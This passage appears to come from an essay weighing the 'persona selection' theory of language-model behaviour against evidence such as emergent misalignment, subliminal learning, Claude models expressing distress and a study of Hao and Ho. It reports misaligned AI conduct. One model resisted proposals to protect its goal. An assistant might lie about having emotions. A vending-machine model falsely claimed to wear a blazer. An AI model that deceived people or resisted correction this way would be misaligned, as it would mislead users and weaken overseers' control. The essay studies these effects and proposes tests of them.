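| After two that the user had asked for as bad examples | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

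The last row assumes that all three would be equally willing to write a bad example on request, so the answers don't help identify which one is writing. The calculation reproduces both emergent misalignment and its disappearance when the user asks for insecure code. Real training adjusts parameters and doesn't perform this calculation, so the rule at best summarizes the result.

Much of the evidence in the article is about emotion. Claude models express distress when users repeatedly ask for something harmful, and Marks and colleagues know of nothing in post-training that would directly reward this. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions got worse at the same time. A developer would be unlikely to train for that, but one might expect it from a model that predicts how a person would react. In another case, a Claude model running a vending machine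 business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

Evidence also comes from models' activations, where researchers found a direction that separates the usual Assistant from other characters. This direction already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations could move a model away from the Assistant end of the direction, and the model then behaved less like an assistant. That would fit Bing's behaviour in its two-hour conversation with Roose, though nobody has published such a measurement for Bing.

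### Objections to the persona selection model

The theory does not explain subliminal learning well. If a model could infer from a list of numbers that their author liked owls, a model from another family should have been able to infer it too.

*Story Imprinting* raises another objection. The assistant picked up habits from the characters in the paper's stories, even though those characters were human. A story that an assistant writes at a user's request is weak evidence of what the assistant itself is like, and the habit of bringing up bees is very unlikely to have come from a character the model already knew.

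The paper suggests a different mechanism. During training, the model enters a certain internal state when someone says "don't" to a helpful character, and it learns to follow that state with talk of bees. When a user says "don't" to the assistant, the model enters a similar state and continues in a similar way. This doesn't require any judgement about who the assistant is.

A defender of persona selection could reply that the stories taught the model something new about helpful people in general, and that the Assistant is a helpful person. That reply is reasonable, but it shows how easily the theory can be made to fit a result it did not predict. The alternative has the same weakness. *Story Imprinting* doesn't say how to measure how similar two internal states are, so anyone can call them similar once a habit has carried over.

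Marks and colleagues explain some other awkward evidence in much the same way. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then yes, then apologised. They suggest that the underlying model was trying to portray a consistent character and failing, like an actor given contradictory directions. They may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour is treated as a failed portrayal, little could refute it. They are themselves unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory covers.

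They also overstate one piece of their evidence. They say that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to pretraining makes the finished assistant worse, but in the main experiment by Tice and colleagues, the finished model trained on such documents gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary model. Descriptions of well-behaved AI did have an effect in the direction that persona selection predicts.

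### Predictions made in advance

The worry is that someone can always find a character to fit the result afterwards. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, training on warm replies led to more mistakes. Such replies could come from a good doctor, in which case we would expect no loss of accuracy, or from a flatterer, in which case we would expect more mistakes. The flatterer seems the obvious answer once we know that mistakes increased.

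The choice of character can matter a great deal. Suppose 20 characters each predict at random whether five measures will rise or fall. A character named before the experiment has a 1 in 32 chance, about 3%, of getting all five right. If researchers can pick the character afterwards, the chance that at least one fits is

1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 47%

Writing down the character and the predictions first removes this advantage. The self-concept study comes fairly close to doing this, because each definition determines which proposals a model should resist. Hao and Ho could hardly have decided after seeing the results that a model trained to identify with its weights should protect its goal.

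Persona selection makes at least one prediction about emotion that researchers could test directly. Marks and colleagues warn that if a developer trains an assistant to deny having emotions, the model may conclude that the Assistant has them and is lying about it. Training the assistant to say that the question is unsettled, and that it was trained to give this answer, might avoid the problem. Researchers could train one copy of a model on denials and another on this alternative answer, then test both for honesty on unrelated subjects. The theory predicts that the copy trained on denials will lie more.

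If the two copies turned out equally honest, a defender could still explain the result away by saying that the model had believed the denials all along, since an AI without feelings isn't lying when it says it has none. To prevent this, before training begins, researchers would have to measure what the model assumes about the Assistant's feelings and state what result they expect in each case.

A correct prediction would also support only the explanations that lead to it. The account based on similar internal states might well predict more lying too, because denying a feeling may put the model in a state similar to the one in which a character hides something. The most useful experiments are those for which the two accounts predict different results.

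What holds in one model may not hold in another. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's answers change when a prompt gives it a different attribute, such as a higher tolerance for risk. The researchers compared seven pairs of models, each a base model and a trained version of it, on 57 attributes. They used 181 questions to estimate how much training had strengthened or weakened the effect of each attribute, then used those estimates to predict answers to 45 new questions.

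These detailed estimates clearly beat a single multiplier for all attributes in only two pairs, OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. Applying one pair's pattern to another usually made predictions worse. Even after Zhou and colleagues adjusted the pattern's overall strength, it predicted less well than the new pair's own single multiplier in 40 of 42 attempts. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so larger assistants may have more in common. But if an experiment showed that flat denials of emotion made Claude less honest, someone would still have to repeat it on ChatGPT to find out whether the same was true there.
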